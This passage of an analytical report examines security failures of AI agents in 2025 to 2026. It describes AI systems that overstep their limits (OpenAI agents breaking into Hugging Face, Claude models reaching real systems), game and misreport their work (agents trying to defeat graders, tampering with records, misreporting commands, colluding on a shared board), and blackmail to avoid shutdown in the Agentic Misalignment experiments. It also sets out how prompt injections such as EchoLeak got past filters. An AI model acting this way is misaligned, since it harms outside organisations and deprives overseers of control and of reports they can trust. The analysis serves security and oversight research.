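| Shavit and colleagues | Complex goals and environments, adaptability, independent execution | Only if it lets the system work with less supervision or in a more complex environment |

Graded accounts of agency suit security work better than a yes-or-no definition because a company can adjust one property at a time. It could let an agent plan for hours but require approval for each payment, which would limit the directness of the agent's effects without limiting its planning. Adding the scores into a single measure of agency would hide which properties the company had limited, and two systems with the same total could need quite different controls.

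The industry also uses the language of goals loosely. In an "agent goal hijack", an attacker gets the model to follow a different instruction. This is easiest when the system has no firm goal of its own and does whatever its context seems to require. Omohundro's chess robot would resist, because following the attacker would make it lose games. A system that anyone can redirect with a sentence is therefore only weakly goal-directed in Omohundro's sense, although the security industry may consider it highly agentic.

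### A leaked credential and a rogue agent

Identity abuse and rogue agents, third and tenth on OWASP's agentic list, show that the word "agentic" can refer to very different properties.

Sotiropoulos illustrates identity abuse with a coding assistant that holds a powerful GitHub token, a digital key that lets it change the settings of a company's code repositories. When the assistant hands a task to a less privileged agent, it also passes on the token. An attacker then sends that agent a crafted request, and the agent, which Sotiropoulos calls a confused deputy, uses the token to make a private repository public or delete it.

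Two conventional programs could fail in almost the same way if one passed its token to the other by mistake and the receiving program accepted requests without checking who sent them. The language model makes the attack easier because the request doesn't have to fit a format that a programmer chose, but the damage depends on what the token allows. A token that worked for only one repository, expired after the task and could not change settings would prevent most of the damage. An auditor could find the problem by checking the token's permissions and where it had been copied, without knowing the agent's goals.

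Sotiropoulos's example of a rogue agent comes from Replit, a platform where people build software with AI. He says an agent invented a maintenance task, ran a command that deleted a production database, and then gave misleading accounts of what it had done. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage here too. But the permissions don't explain why the agent chose to delete the database, and an auditor who read them beforehand would have learned only that the agent was able to delete it.

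The entry covers several reasons an agent might deviate from its purpose. Its definition begins with "compromised or malicious agents", but the Replit example involves no attacker, and the launch post refers to misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. An outsider may have redirected the agent, the agent may have made a mistake, or it may be pursuing an objective its owner doesn't want. Engineers would respond to the first with better separation of untrusted text, the second with better testing and the third with different training. An invented maintenance task looks more like a mistake than a sign of a lasting goal. A false report afterwards doesn't settle the matter, since language models also produce false statements that serve no goal. Sotiropoulos himself warns that such "deceptive" behaviour is "not a Terminator movie".

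The official documents also classify this kind of failure differently. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy treats an agent that deletes a database's old entries as a safety problem. OWASP counts rogue agents as a security risk, and NIST's third category includes uncompromised models that damage data. A company that followed only Microsoft's original division might assign such failures to the team responsible for bias and harmful content rather than to its security team.

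Each of the two risks can also exist without the other. A nightly backup script with an administrator's password poses most of the credential risk, although it has no goals and never departs from its code. A system that planned persistently toward an unwanted goal but had no tools or network access would worry researchers who study goal-directedness, yet it would score close to zero for excessive agency. A security team can assess the script by reading its permissions, but to assess the planner it has to observe the system's behavior in many situations, including ones where ignoring instructions would help the system reach its goal.

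## 2025 to 2026: attacks on deployed agents and what caused them

The industry's lists mostly describe what could go wrong with an agent. Attacks on deployed products show which of these problems have occurred. The published cases have very different causes. Some would have affected any program with the same permissions, others needed a model that follows instructions in the text it reads, and several involved both.

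### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers a worker's questions by searching their emails and documents. The security firm Aim Labs discovered it in 2025. An attacker could use it to steal data by sending a single email, as *EchoLeak* (2025) explains step by step:

1. The email contained instructions mild enough to get past Microsoft's prompt injection filter.
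2. When Copilot retrieved the email while answering a question, the instructions led it to write a link to the attacker's server with private data inside the web address. Copilot's safeguards caught outside links in the usual format but missed a less common one, in which the address appears separately from the link's text.
3. The worker would still have had to click the link. The attacker avoided this by using an image, which the browser loads automatically.
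4. The browser could load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams address that would fetch an image from elsewhere, so the request still reached the attacker.

Copilot used the employee's access rights, so the attacker could have obtained anything Copilot retrieved for the employee. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no affected customers.

An ordinary mail program with the same access would not have leaked the data. It might have loaded an image from the attacker's server, but the image's address could not have contained the secret, because the attacker had to write it before sending the email and didn't know the secret. Copilot added the secret to the address. A standalone model could write the same link if someone pasted the email into it, but it would have no private documents to draw on.

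Neither substitute reproduces the leak, but Copilot hardly acted as an agent. It retrieved some text and wrote one answer, and the browser carried out the remaining steps. The last two steps involved familiar web security problems. A stricter list of approved sites would have prevented the leak, even if the model were just as easy to fool.

### The tampered Amazon Q extension

In July 2025 an attacker tampered with the Amazon Q Developer extension, a coding assistant for the Visual Studio Code editor. In its security bulletin, Amazon blamed an access token with excessive permissions in the extension's automated build system. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process sent that code to users in version 1.84.0. The code was meant to start the Q agent with approval prompts turned off and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud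 resources. A syntax error stopped the code from running, and Amazon found no damage to customers' systems.

Any editor extension with the same build system would have been vulnerable to this attack. Someone who can add code to an extension can delete files with a conventional command, without using an agent. A standalone model that received the attacker's prompt could only have written about deleting files.

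The agent gave the attacker some flexibility. A conventional script has to specify what to delete, whereas an agent could find out which cloud accounts a computer can reach and choose commands to suit them. A scanner that looks for destructive code may also miss a request in plain English. But the attacker got in through an ordinary supply-chain weakness, and a token with narrower permissions would have prevented the attack.

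### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the developer Peter Steinberger first released as Clawdbot in late 2025. It runs on the user's computer, takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack, and can run commands, read files and operate a browser. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that it passed 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026. Its early security problems had at least four separate causes.

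The best-known flaw is CVE-2026-25253, numbered in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. OpenClaw's users control it through a web page that connects to a gateway, the program that passes messages between the agent's parts. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected immediately and sent the user's stored token to that address. If a user clicked an attacker's crafted link, the attacker received the token and could use it to connect to the real gateway, change the sandbox settings and run commands on the user's computer. Setting the gateway to accept only local connections didn't prevent the attack, because the user's own browser made the first outgoing connection.

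Web developers call this kind of error WebSocket hijacking, after the type of connection. The language model played no part in the theft, and a conventional remote-control program with the same mistake would also have lost its token. A standalone model has no gateway or token, so this attack would not apply to it.

Poor configuration exposed other users. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* reports that a researcher found nearly a thousand OpenClaw installations on the internet with no authentication. OpenClaw trusted any connection from its own computer. Some owners ran it behind a badly configured proxy, a server that forwards outside requests, so requests from strangers appeared to be local. Another researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, obtained months of chat history and passwords for connected services, and could run commands as an administrator.

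MITRE (2026), a non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, considers such exposure unique because an intruder can take over the agent and use its skills by typing requests into its chat window. This is convenient, but an unprotected administration page with a command line would give the intruder the same control. The wide range of accounts that people had connected to OpenClaw made the exposure worse.

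Criminals also filled OpenClaw's marketplace with malicious skills, the add-ons that extend what the agent can do. Kaspersky counted more than 230 between 27 January and 1 February, and Microsoft later gave a total of 336. Many were disguised as trading bots or financial assistants and required a supporting program that stole browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Suwansathit and colleagues examined one advertised as a source of Yahoo Finance data. Its instructions listed a malicious download as a requirement, and the agent relayed this to the user, who was expected to install the download.

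This trick also works in stores for browser extensions and software packages, and a standalone model would probably repeat the installation advice if someone showed it the text. The agent may mainly add credibility, since people could be more willing to follow a step that their own assistant recommends. Suwansathit and colleagues stress that the malware escaped OpenClaw's command checks, but this happened because a person ran it, which would also defeat a conventional program's command checks.

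Prompt injection caused the remaining problems. In one demonstration, described by Kaspersky, Matvey Kukuy sent an email to an inbox connected to OpenClaw and asked the agent to check the mail, and it handed over a private key from the computer. In another, reported by MITRE, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer built a web page that imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to organise its prompt. The page led the model to run a script that added instructions to the agent's future system prompts. The researchers could then send the agent new commands from a remote server.

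An ordinary program would not treat an email or a web page as a request, and a standalone model could not read the key or run the script. These two attacks therefore most plausibly depended on agency, but both were demonstrations by researchers. The clearest criminal campaign against OpenClaw's users relied on people installing malware themselves.

MITRE draws a stronger conclusion, that such systems introduce "entirely new exploit execution paths" that traditional security models don't cover. Its own table gives this mixed support, listing seven new techniques as unique to OpenClaw but noting that others had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere. MITRE rates most techniques as "demonstrated" and only a few, including supply-chain compromise and data theft through an agent's tools, as "realized".

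### Claude for Chrome and Meta's assistant

The forged-click flaw in Claude for Chrome, which became public in July 2026, was an ordinary programming error like CVE-2026-25253, but a standalone model would not have had access to a mailbox. Constantin presents it as one of four demonstrations from about ten days that month and argues that all four share the same flaw. They may share the same danger, an agent's access to valuable accounts. But the fixes have little in common, because poisoned memory deceives the model and a forged click doesn't.

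The attack on Meta's AI assistant mentioned earlier, in which a stranger tried to reroute a celebrity's recovery email, was real, and its cause lay closer to the agent's decisions. The assistant had permission to perform each operation, but nobody had approved that particular sequence in advance. A conventional account-recovery form could have the same gap if its programmer forgot an identity check, but the form would always follow the same steps, so a tester could find the gap by working through them. A standalone model could have given the stranger bad advice but could not have changed the account.

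### What the totals count

An audit in late January 2026 found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, eight of them critical, and 99 CVEs appeared in 2025 for software related to MCP. Reports about agents often cite these totals, and Microsoft cites both to explain why it revised its taxonomy. Neither total shows how many of the flaws were of a new kind, and both depend heavily on what people chose to count.

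For OpenClaw alone, the published totals range from about ten to more than a thousand. *ASTELD* (2026) collected figures from public trackers, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) retrieved the project's published advisories from GitHub, and OpenClaw's blog gives the number of reports it received.

| What the source counted | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Published CVEs in the first five months or so | More than 10 | *ASTELD* |
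| Findings in the January audit | 512 | Kaspersky |
| Advisories, 31 January to 15 April | 470 | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| Advisories, 31 January to 15 May | 602 | *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* |
| All reports received, 10 January to 30 April | 1,309 | OpenClaw |

OpenClaw's maintainers published 535 of the 1,309 reports and closed 746 as invalid. Reporters rated 109 of the flaws critical, and the maintainers rejected 95 of those reports (87%). Steinberger says that some reporters objected to the agent running commands at all, which is what people install it to do. The maintainers have an incentive to reject reports, and they wrote the policy that defines expected behaviour. Even so, a rejection rate that high suggests that raw totals include many invalid reports.

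The figure of 512 probably does as well. According to *Second security audit (Medium article)*, a page in a community guide to OpenClaw, the audit used automated scanners and AI, and none of its eight critical findings was exploitable as described. The guide also relies partly on AI models, so its verdict needs independent support, and a larger scan provides some. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search more than 19,000 MCP server repositories and found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable. At that rate, about 21 of the 512 findings would be real, though the two scans may not have been equally accurate.

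The 99 MCP entries come from an analysis by Arve Kjoelen, a former head of security at McAfee. His post, *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis*, promotes a security product called Helmet. He reports that about 60% of the entries involved command injection, a decades-old type of error in which a program passes unchecked input to the system's command line.

Two other groups searched for "MCP" in vulnerability databases and kept far fewer entries. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) found 119 records from January 2025 to February 2026, of which 108 were valid and distinct. In 72 of these, "MCP" meant something else, such as a type of chip packaging. Removing those, eight more that mentioned the protocol only in passing, and four with incomplete or unconfirmed information left 24. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via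 Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) started with 116 entries and kept 35, even though it included only open-source servers and the first study also included clients and development kits. Differences in judgement therefore affect the count even when the searches are almost the same.

A single mistake can also produce many entries. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* attributes ten CVEs in different products to one decision in the design of MCP. A CVE records that some version of a product is faulty, so the number of entries doesn't show how many of the attacks are new. A thousand entries could result from careless programming, such as missing input checks, in a popular new kind of software.

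### Conventional and agent-specific flaws

Studies that classify each flaw are more useful for judging whether the flaws are of a new kind. Of the 24 flaws in He and colleagues' sample, seven were command injections, five were path traversals (which let an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder) and four allowed remote code execution by other means. The researchers traced 18 of the 24 to insufficient input checking, and they note that attackers can exploit the server bugs directly, without involving a language model.

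Shi and colleagues added 18 flaws from GitHub discussions to their 35 database entries, for a total of 53 flaws in 45 servers. They classed 81% as "taint-style", meaning that untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation without adequate checks. One such flaw was in Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain text. It checked only that the user had supplied an address, so an attacker could make it fetch private pages from the server's own network.

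The flaw in Markdownify is conventional, but attackers may reach it in an unconventional way. In an ordinary web application, the attacker types the harmful address into a form, whereas in an agent the model supplies the address, so the attacker has to influence the model first. The same applies to a flaw in Anthropic's server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The server passed arguments to Git without checking them properly, and He and colleagues point out that a prompt injection could supply a harmful argument. A study would count this flaw as conventional if it classified the faulty code, but could count it as agent-specific if it classified the attack. Repairing the code stops the attack under either classification.

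Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 OpenClaw advisories by the part of the system in which the vulnerable operation occurred.

| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Authenticates connections and passes messages | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | Receive requests from apps such as Telegram | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which system commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
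| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's decisions into actions | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | Confines the agent's tools in a sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Install and load outside additions | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Holds everything the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other parts | Connect to the operating system, model provider and other agents | 6 | 1.3% |

Many of the flaws are familiar, although a flaw's location doesn't establish whether it is new. Thirteen advisories describe OpenClaw checking a sender's name against a list of approved people, even though senders could change their own names. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, for example, anyone who changed their display name to "alice" could give orders to an agent that accepted orders from Alice. A conventional chatbot with fixed commands could have the same flaw.

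The command policy is harder to classify. It compared the text of each command with an approved list, so attackers could evade it by writing a forbidden command differently, for instance by splitting it over two lines. Developers of conventional filters have made similar errors, but OpenClaw needs the policy mainly because a model composes its commands at run time. A conventional program with a fixed set of commands would have less need for one.

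Only 11 advisories concerned the context window, where prompt injection takes effect. In one, OpenClaw copied a Slack channel's description into its system prompt, so anyone who could edit the description could give the agent instructions. The low share probably understates the danger, because an advisory usually names a faulty version and a corrected one, which suits a missing check in the code. A corrected version can close one route for hostile text, but developers can't release a model that is immune to such text. Suwansathit and colleagues also argue that prompt injection can make other safeguards irrelevant, because a manipulated model may request an action that the command policy permits.

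Red Hat describes two MCP cases that show this difference. It blames the first on poor separation of contexts and permissions rather than a classic bug in the server. In the second, Anthropic's file server checked only whether a path began with the name of a permitted folder, so a server that allowed a folder called "project" would also allow a neighbouring one called "project-private". A few lines of code can correct that check, while the first case requires limits on what the agent can reach.

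Some studies used methods that could find little except conventional flaws. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) searched the code of open-source MCP servers for standard categories of weakness, but prompt injection usually involves no faulty line of code that such a search could detect. The security vendor Endor Labs reports that 82% of 2,614 MCP implementations use file operations prone to path traversal. That figure counts every program that contains these operations, including any that perform them safely.

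Together, these studies show that most recorded flaws in agent software are conventional. But the records capture coding errors much better than manipulated models, so the studies don't show that most of the risk is conventional.

### Prompt injection on the open web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) provide the best available measurement of prompt injection outside the laboratory. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They looked for 3,963 phrases, such as commands to ignore previous instructions. Reviewers then checked the matches, individually or in groups of similar cases, to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

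Researchers confirmed 12,075 prompt injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million. Two services that scan for internet-connected machines supplied another 3,312, for a total of 15,387. About 70% of the injected instructions were in parts of a page that browsers don't display.

Site operators had placed 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites, and contributors such as people posting job advertisements had placed another 18%. Comments and other user posts accounted for less than 2%. Around 4,000 injections were meant to protect content, 3,000 to detect AI bots, and about 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. The most common template was an instruction to output random numbers. Most of the injections were not attacks in the usual sense, and many operators seem to be using them as a more aggressive version of robots.txt, the file that lists which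 pages automated visitors should avoid.

The researchers tested the instructions in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised affected pages. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. The trials involved summaries rather than agents with tools, so they indicate how often models follow such instructions but don't measure the resulting harm.

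The search would have missed many serious attacks. A careful attacker avoids well-known phrases, as the EchoLeak email did to pass Microsoft's filter, and a public web archive doesn't include private emails or documents. Khodayari and colleagues establish that people do plant instructions for AI systems, but we can learn little about targeted theft from their figure of eight pages per million.

### Gaps in the record

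Security researchers look for flaws in the products that get the most attention. Steinberger calls a CVE against OpenClaw a "career trophy", and the security company AISLE published a leaderboard of OpenClaw disclosures in which it ranked itself first, with 15 of 73 advisories. OpenClaw maintainers told GitHub that some contributors ran automated "software factories" that searched the project for issues. An obscure agent with worse security could easily have no advisories. Successful attacks may also go unreported, especially if the victim sees only a valid action by an authorised program.

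Nobody knows how many agents are in use, so nobody can calculate what share of them attackers have compromised. Counts of exposed systems don't provide the total. SecurityWeek reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 21,639 exposed OpenClaw installations on 31 January 2026. *ASTELD* later cites reports of more than 500,000 reachable from the internet, of which over 15,000 were open to known attacks. These counts exclude agents behind a firewall, and a reachable installation has not necessarily been compromised.

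Articles about agents also tend to mix demonstrations with crimes. The Helmet post lists incidents involving GitHub, WhatsApp, Supabase and Atlassian among the largest MCP "breaches", but the GitHub and WhatsApp attacks were demonstrations by the research firm Invariant Labs. Demonstrations can also use unusual settings. In the paper *Agents of Chaos*, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Steinberger complains that these agents had administrator rights and disabled safeguards, and says that OpenClaw's design assumes one trusted user per agent. That is a fair reason not to treat the results as typical, but it doesn't help people who share an agent without knowing about the one-user assumption.

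Some of the most quoted figures come from companies that sell protection for agents and benefit from large totals, while OpenClaw benefits from small ones. Anthropic, which sells agents, told NIST in March 2026 that the threats it listed, including prompt injection, poisoned memory and compromised tools, came from its research and testing "rather than observed incidents". It added that most attackers could still earn more from phishing or ransomware than from attacking agents, but expected this to change as agents gained access to more valuable data.

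Anthropic was describing its own list, and criminals had already used OpenClaw's marketplace to distribute malware more than a month earlier. Evidence of hostile interest has grown since March. Khodayari and colleagues published their measurements in April, and Microsoft called tool poisoning a "live attack surface" in June. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to aim prompt injections at agents. These accounts make it harder to treat attacks on agents as only a laboratory problem, but they don't show how many people or companies have lost money or data to prompt injection. OpenAI's agents did breach Hugging Face's security in July, but no outsider had hijacked them.

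## 2025 to 2026: security breaches by agents with no attacker

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test. Nobody had planted hostile text for them to read or asked them to attack the company. In breaches like this, the agent is uncompromised, meaning that no attacker has altered or manipulated it and no user is deliberately misusing it. These breaches come closest to what AI researchers traditionally meant by agency, because the harm results from how a system pursues an outcome.

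### Anthropic's argument to NIST

In March 2026, four months before the break-in, Anthropic told NIST that existing security guidance has no category for an uncompromised agent that does harm while staying within its permissions. Anthropic's calendar and salary examples, described earlier, involve an agent that finds a route nobody meant to authorise. In its third example, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person. The user wants to delete only that person's emails from the last month, but the agent deletes every email that meets either condition.

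Anthropic thinks the US definition of a security incident, which covers acts "without lawful authority", misses such cases. The user had given the agent access to the calendar, so it arguably had authority, and no confidentiality rule was technically broken in the salary example. Anthropic finds that NIST's guidance also assumes throughout that harm comes from an outside attacker or a malicious user. All seven sample incidents in NIST's guide to incident response begin with "an attacker". A 2024 draft of NIST's guidance on generative AI listed misaligned goals as a risk, but the final version left them out.

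The gap is real but narrower than Anthropic suggests. The legal definition also covers violations of an organisation's security policies or acceptable-use rules. A company that forbids its agent to message people could therefore treat the calendar case as an incident, provided it worded the rule broadly enough to include channels nobody had thought of. In the email case, the agent destroys data that the user wanted to keep, which is an ordinary loss of integrity and availability. The salary case resembles the inference problem, studied by database researchers since the 1970s, in which someone deduces a protected fact from permitted queries. In their studies a curious person chose the queries, whereas an agent may choose them while working on something else.

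### The Agentic Misalignment experiments

Anthropic's three examples were hypothetical, but its researchers had already tested whether agents would deliberately harm an organisation they worked for. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the agent reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and replace it with a system with different goals. It also reads that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

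The researchers separately varied the threat of replacement and a conflict between the agent's goal and the company's plans. Either alone could produce harmful behaviour. In another scenario, agents leaked confidential designs to a competitor whose aims matched their own, a clear breach of confidentiality by a user with valid access. Telling the agents not to do such things reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

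The main objection is that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers closed off most harmless options and put the affair and the shutdown in the same few emails, which made blackmail the obvious next step in the story. A model trained on a lot of fiction may have just continued it. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged the artificiality and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. This makes role-play alone a less likely explanation, although a model's statement about its situation is unreliable evidence of what caused its behaviour. The experiments show that such behaviour is possible but are little evidence of how often it would occur in an ordinary office.

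In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic says it has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. It also describes new case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person to act for them. Better results on published scenarios may therefore not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The instructions said that any other method would fail. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability. Each agent ran in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but all could install software from the same internal package store.

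The two main accounts of what followed are METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published on the same day. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. For the investigation, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
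| May | During training, agents that cannot reach files they need begin leaving notes for each other in the package store |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to the store |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | The agents' activity crashes the store; OpenAI repairs the flaws it knows about, starts a fresh copy and resumes testing |
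| 8 July | An agent with an impossible task starts a new message board in the store, and agents reach the internet |
| 10 July | An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials online and posts them to the board |
| 11 July | Agents upload a malicious dataset that exposes files on Hugging Face's servers, then run their own commands there |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
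| 19 and 20 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems, and the resulting alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in |

About 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack. METR says about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained administrator access to one group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

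The agents did not need to attack anyone to pass their tests, because within hours of starting the board they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right answer to any task. But they had also read the benchmark's paper and inferred that an automated judge would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such judge, but the agents spent days trying to defeat one. They prepared easier versions of the programs they had to attack and looked for ways to tamper with the grading and the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found small trial entries that misreported what a command had done. It found no large-scale falsification.

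Hugging Face seemed a promising place to find records of other runs, which might reveal how the grading worked. METR used an AI model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Under this classification, most agents had several motives: 97 sought information about the grader or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 sought shared resources such as credentials, and 21 wanted to help other agents. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader, while OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The difference between the two accounts may be small, because the same private records could have served both purposes and METR did not have time to check the classifications closely.

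The agents often noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One carried on after writing "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Another identified the activity as malicious and stayed out. A third had found the stolen credentials but vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, on the grounds that this would be social engineering. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

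The investigation left much uncertain. OpenAI asked the investigators seven questions about the period up to 13 July. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the research model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, so nobody knows what they would have submitted. METR could not determine why they stopped.

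One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, commented that OpenAI's power to redact the report made it less than independent. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

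### Other agents that exceeded their task

Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, all in evaluations built by one outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In one case, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, according to Fortune (2026). In another, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise. These agents had false information about where they were, so the cases are weaker evidence of disregard for limits than the Hugging Face break-in is.

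When Anthropic rebuilt one of the scenarios as a real simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than the older Mythos 5, but still at rates the company found concerning. They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. The test therefore doesn't show what they would do if they concluded that the targets were real.

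The UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Other cases began outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that the owner had put behind a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than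 the earlier intrusions.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including one about the murder. Its tip claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit using forms. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives. Because anyone may use the form, the model did not break through any barrier, which makes the incident a real counterpart to Anthropic's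 calendar example.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Discovery was slow in several of these cases. The Philadelphia police complained of a two-month delay, and Fortune reports that none of the organisations in Anthropic's July cases had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic told them.

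### Three explanations

One explanation is that training taught the models to game their tests. OpenAI found evidence for this in their earlier training, where similar behaviour had been rewarded. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and studying the outputs. It found a way to read the hidden copy, submitted an exact duplicate and received the reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, although the site gave it no way to set one. It took full control of the computer, changed the time and received the reward.

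OpenAI also found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that serious unauthorised sharing between agents rose sharply. This is good evidence that training strengthened the behaviour. A comparison with a model trained without those rewards would be stronger, because other things also change during training.

Another explanation is that the agents were too persistent. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working on difficult problems, and agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. The agents persisted in seeking a passing score, but they broke their instructions by using methods those instructions excluded. Excessive instruction-following fits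 the Philadelphia tip better. The model was supposed to invent tasks and carry them out, and it did so on a page where a made-up submission could mislead a murder inquiry.

The third explanation is an ordinary failure of isolation and permissions. OpenAI gave many workloads the same credentials for a shared package store, the store had undiscovered flaws, and staff let a run continue after an alert. Without a shared service that could reach the internet, the agents would probably have stayed in their sandboxes. This explains how they got out but not why they tried. A conventional test program in the same sandbox would have reported an error when its task proved impossible. In the UK institute's test, the agents already had internet access and still went beyond their task in about a fifth of runs.

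These explanations are compatible, and the break-in at Hugging Face seems to have needed all three conditions. After the incident, OpenAI ran a model on ExploitGym with the scaffold and system prompt used in its products, and measured how often the model compromised infrastructure. In preliminary experiments, this setup could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. If that result holds up, the behaviour depends heavily on a model's instructions and surroundings as well as its training, and developers can reduce it without retraining.

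The break-in also counts as a risk distinct to agents under both comparisons used so far. An ordinary program with the agents' permissions would not have looked for a way out, and a standalone model could have described an attack but not carried one out.

### Whether earlier software did the same

Anthropic told NIST that harm by an uncompromised system "barely existed" in traditional software, because software does not pursue objectives. The best-known possible counterexample is the Morris worm of November 1988. Robert Morris, the Cornell graduate student who wrote it, said he had not meant to do damage. Each copy checked whether the worm was already running on a machine. Administrators could have stopped it by faking a "yes", so Morris made the program ignore that answer one time in seven. This was so often that copies piled up until thousands of computers became unusable.

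Morris intended the break-ins, though not the damage. He chose the flaws the worm used and wrote the code that exploited them. A US appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to gain unauthorised access, not that he meant to cause harm. At Hugging Face, no person appears to have intended even the access.

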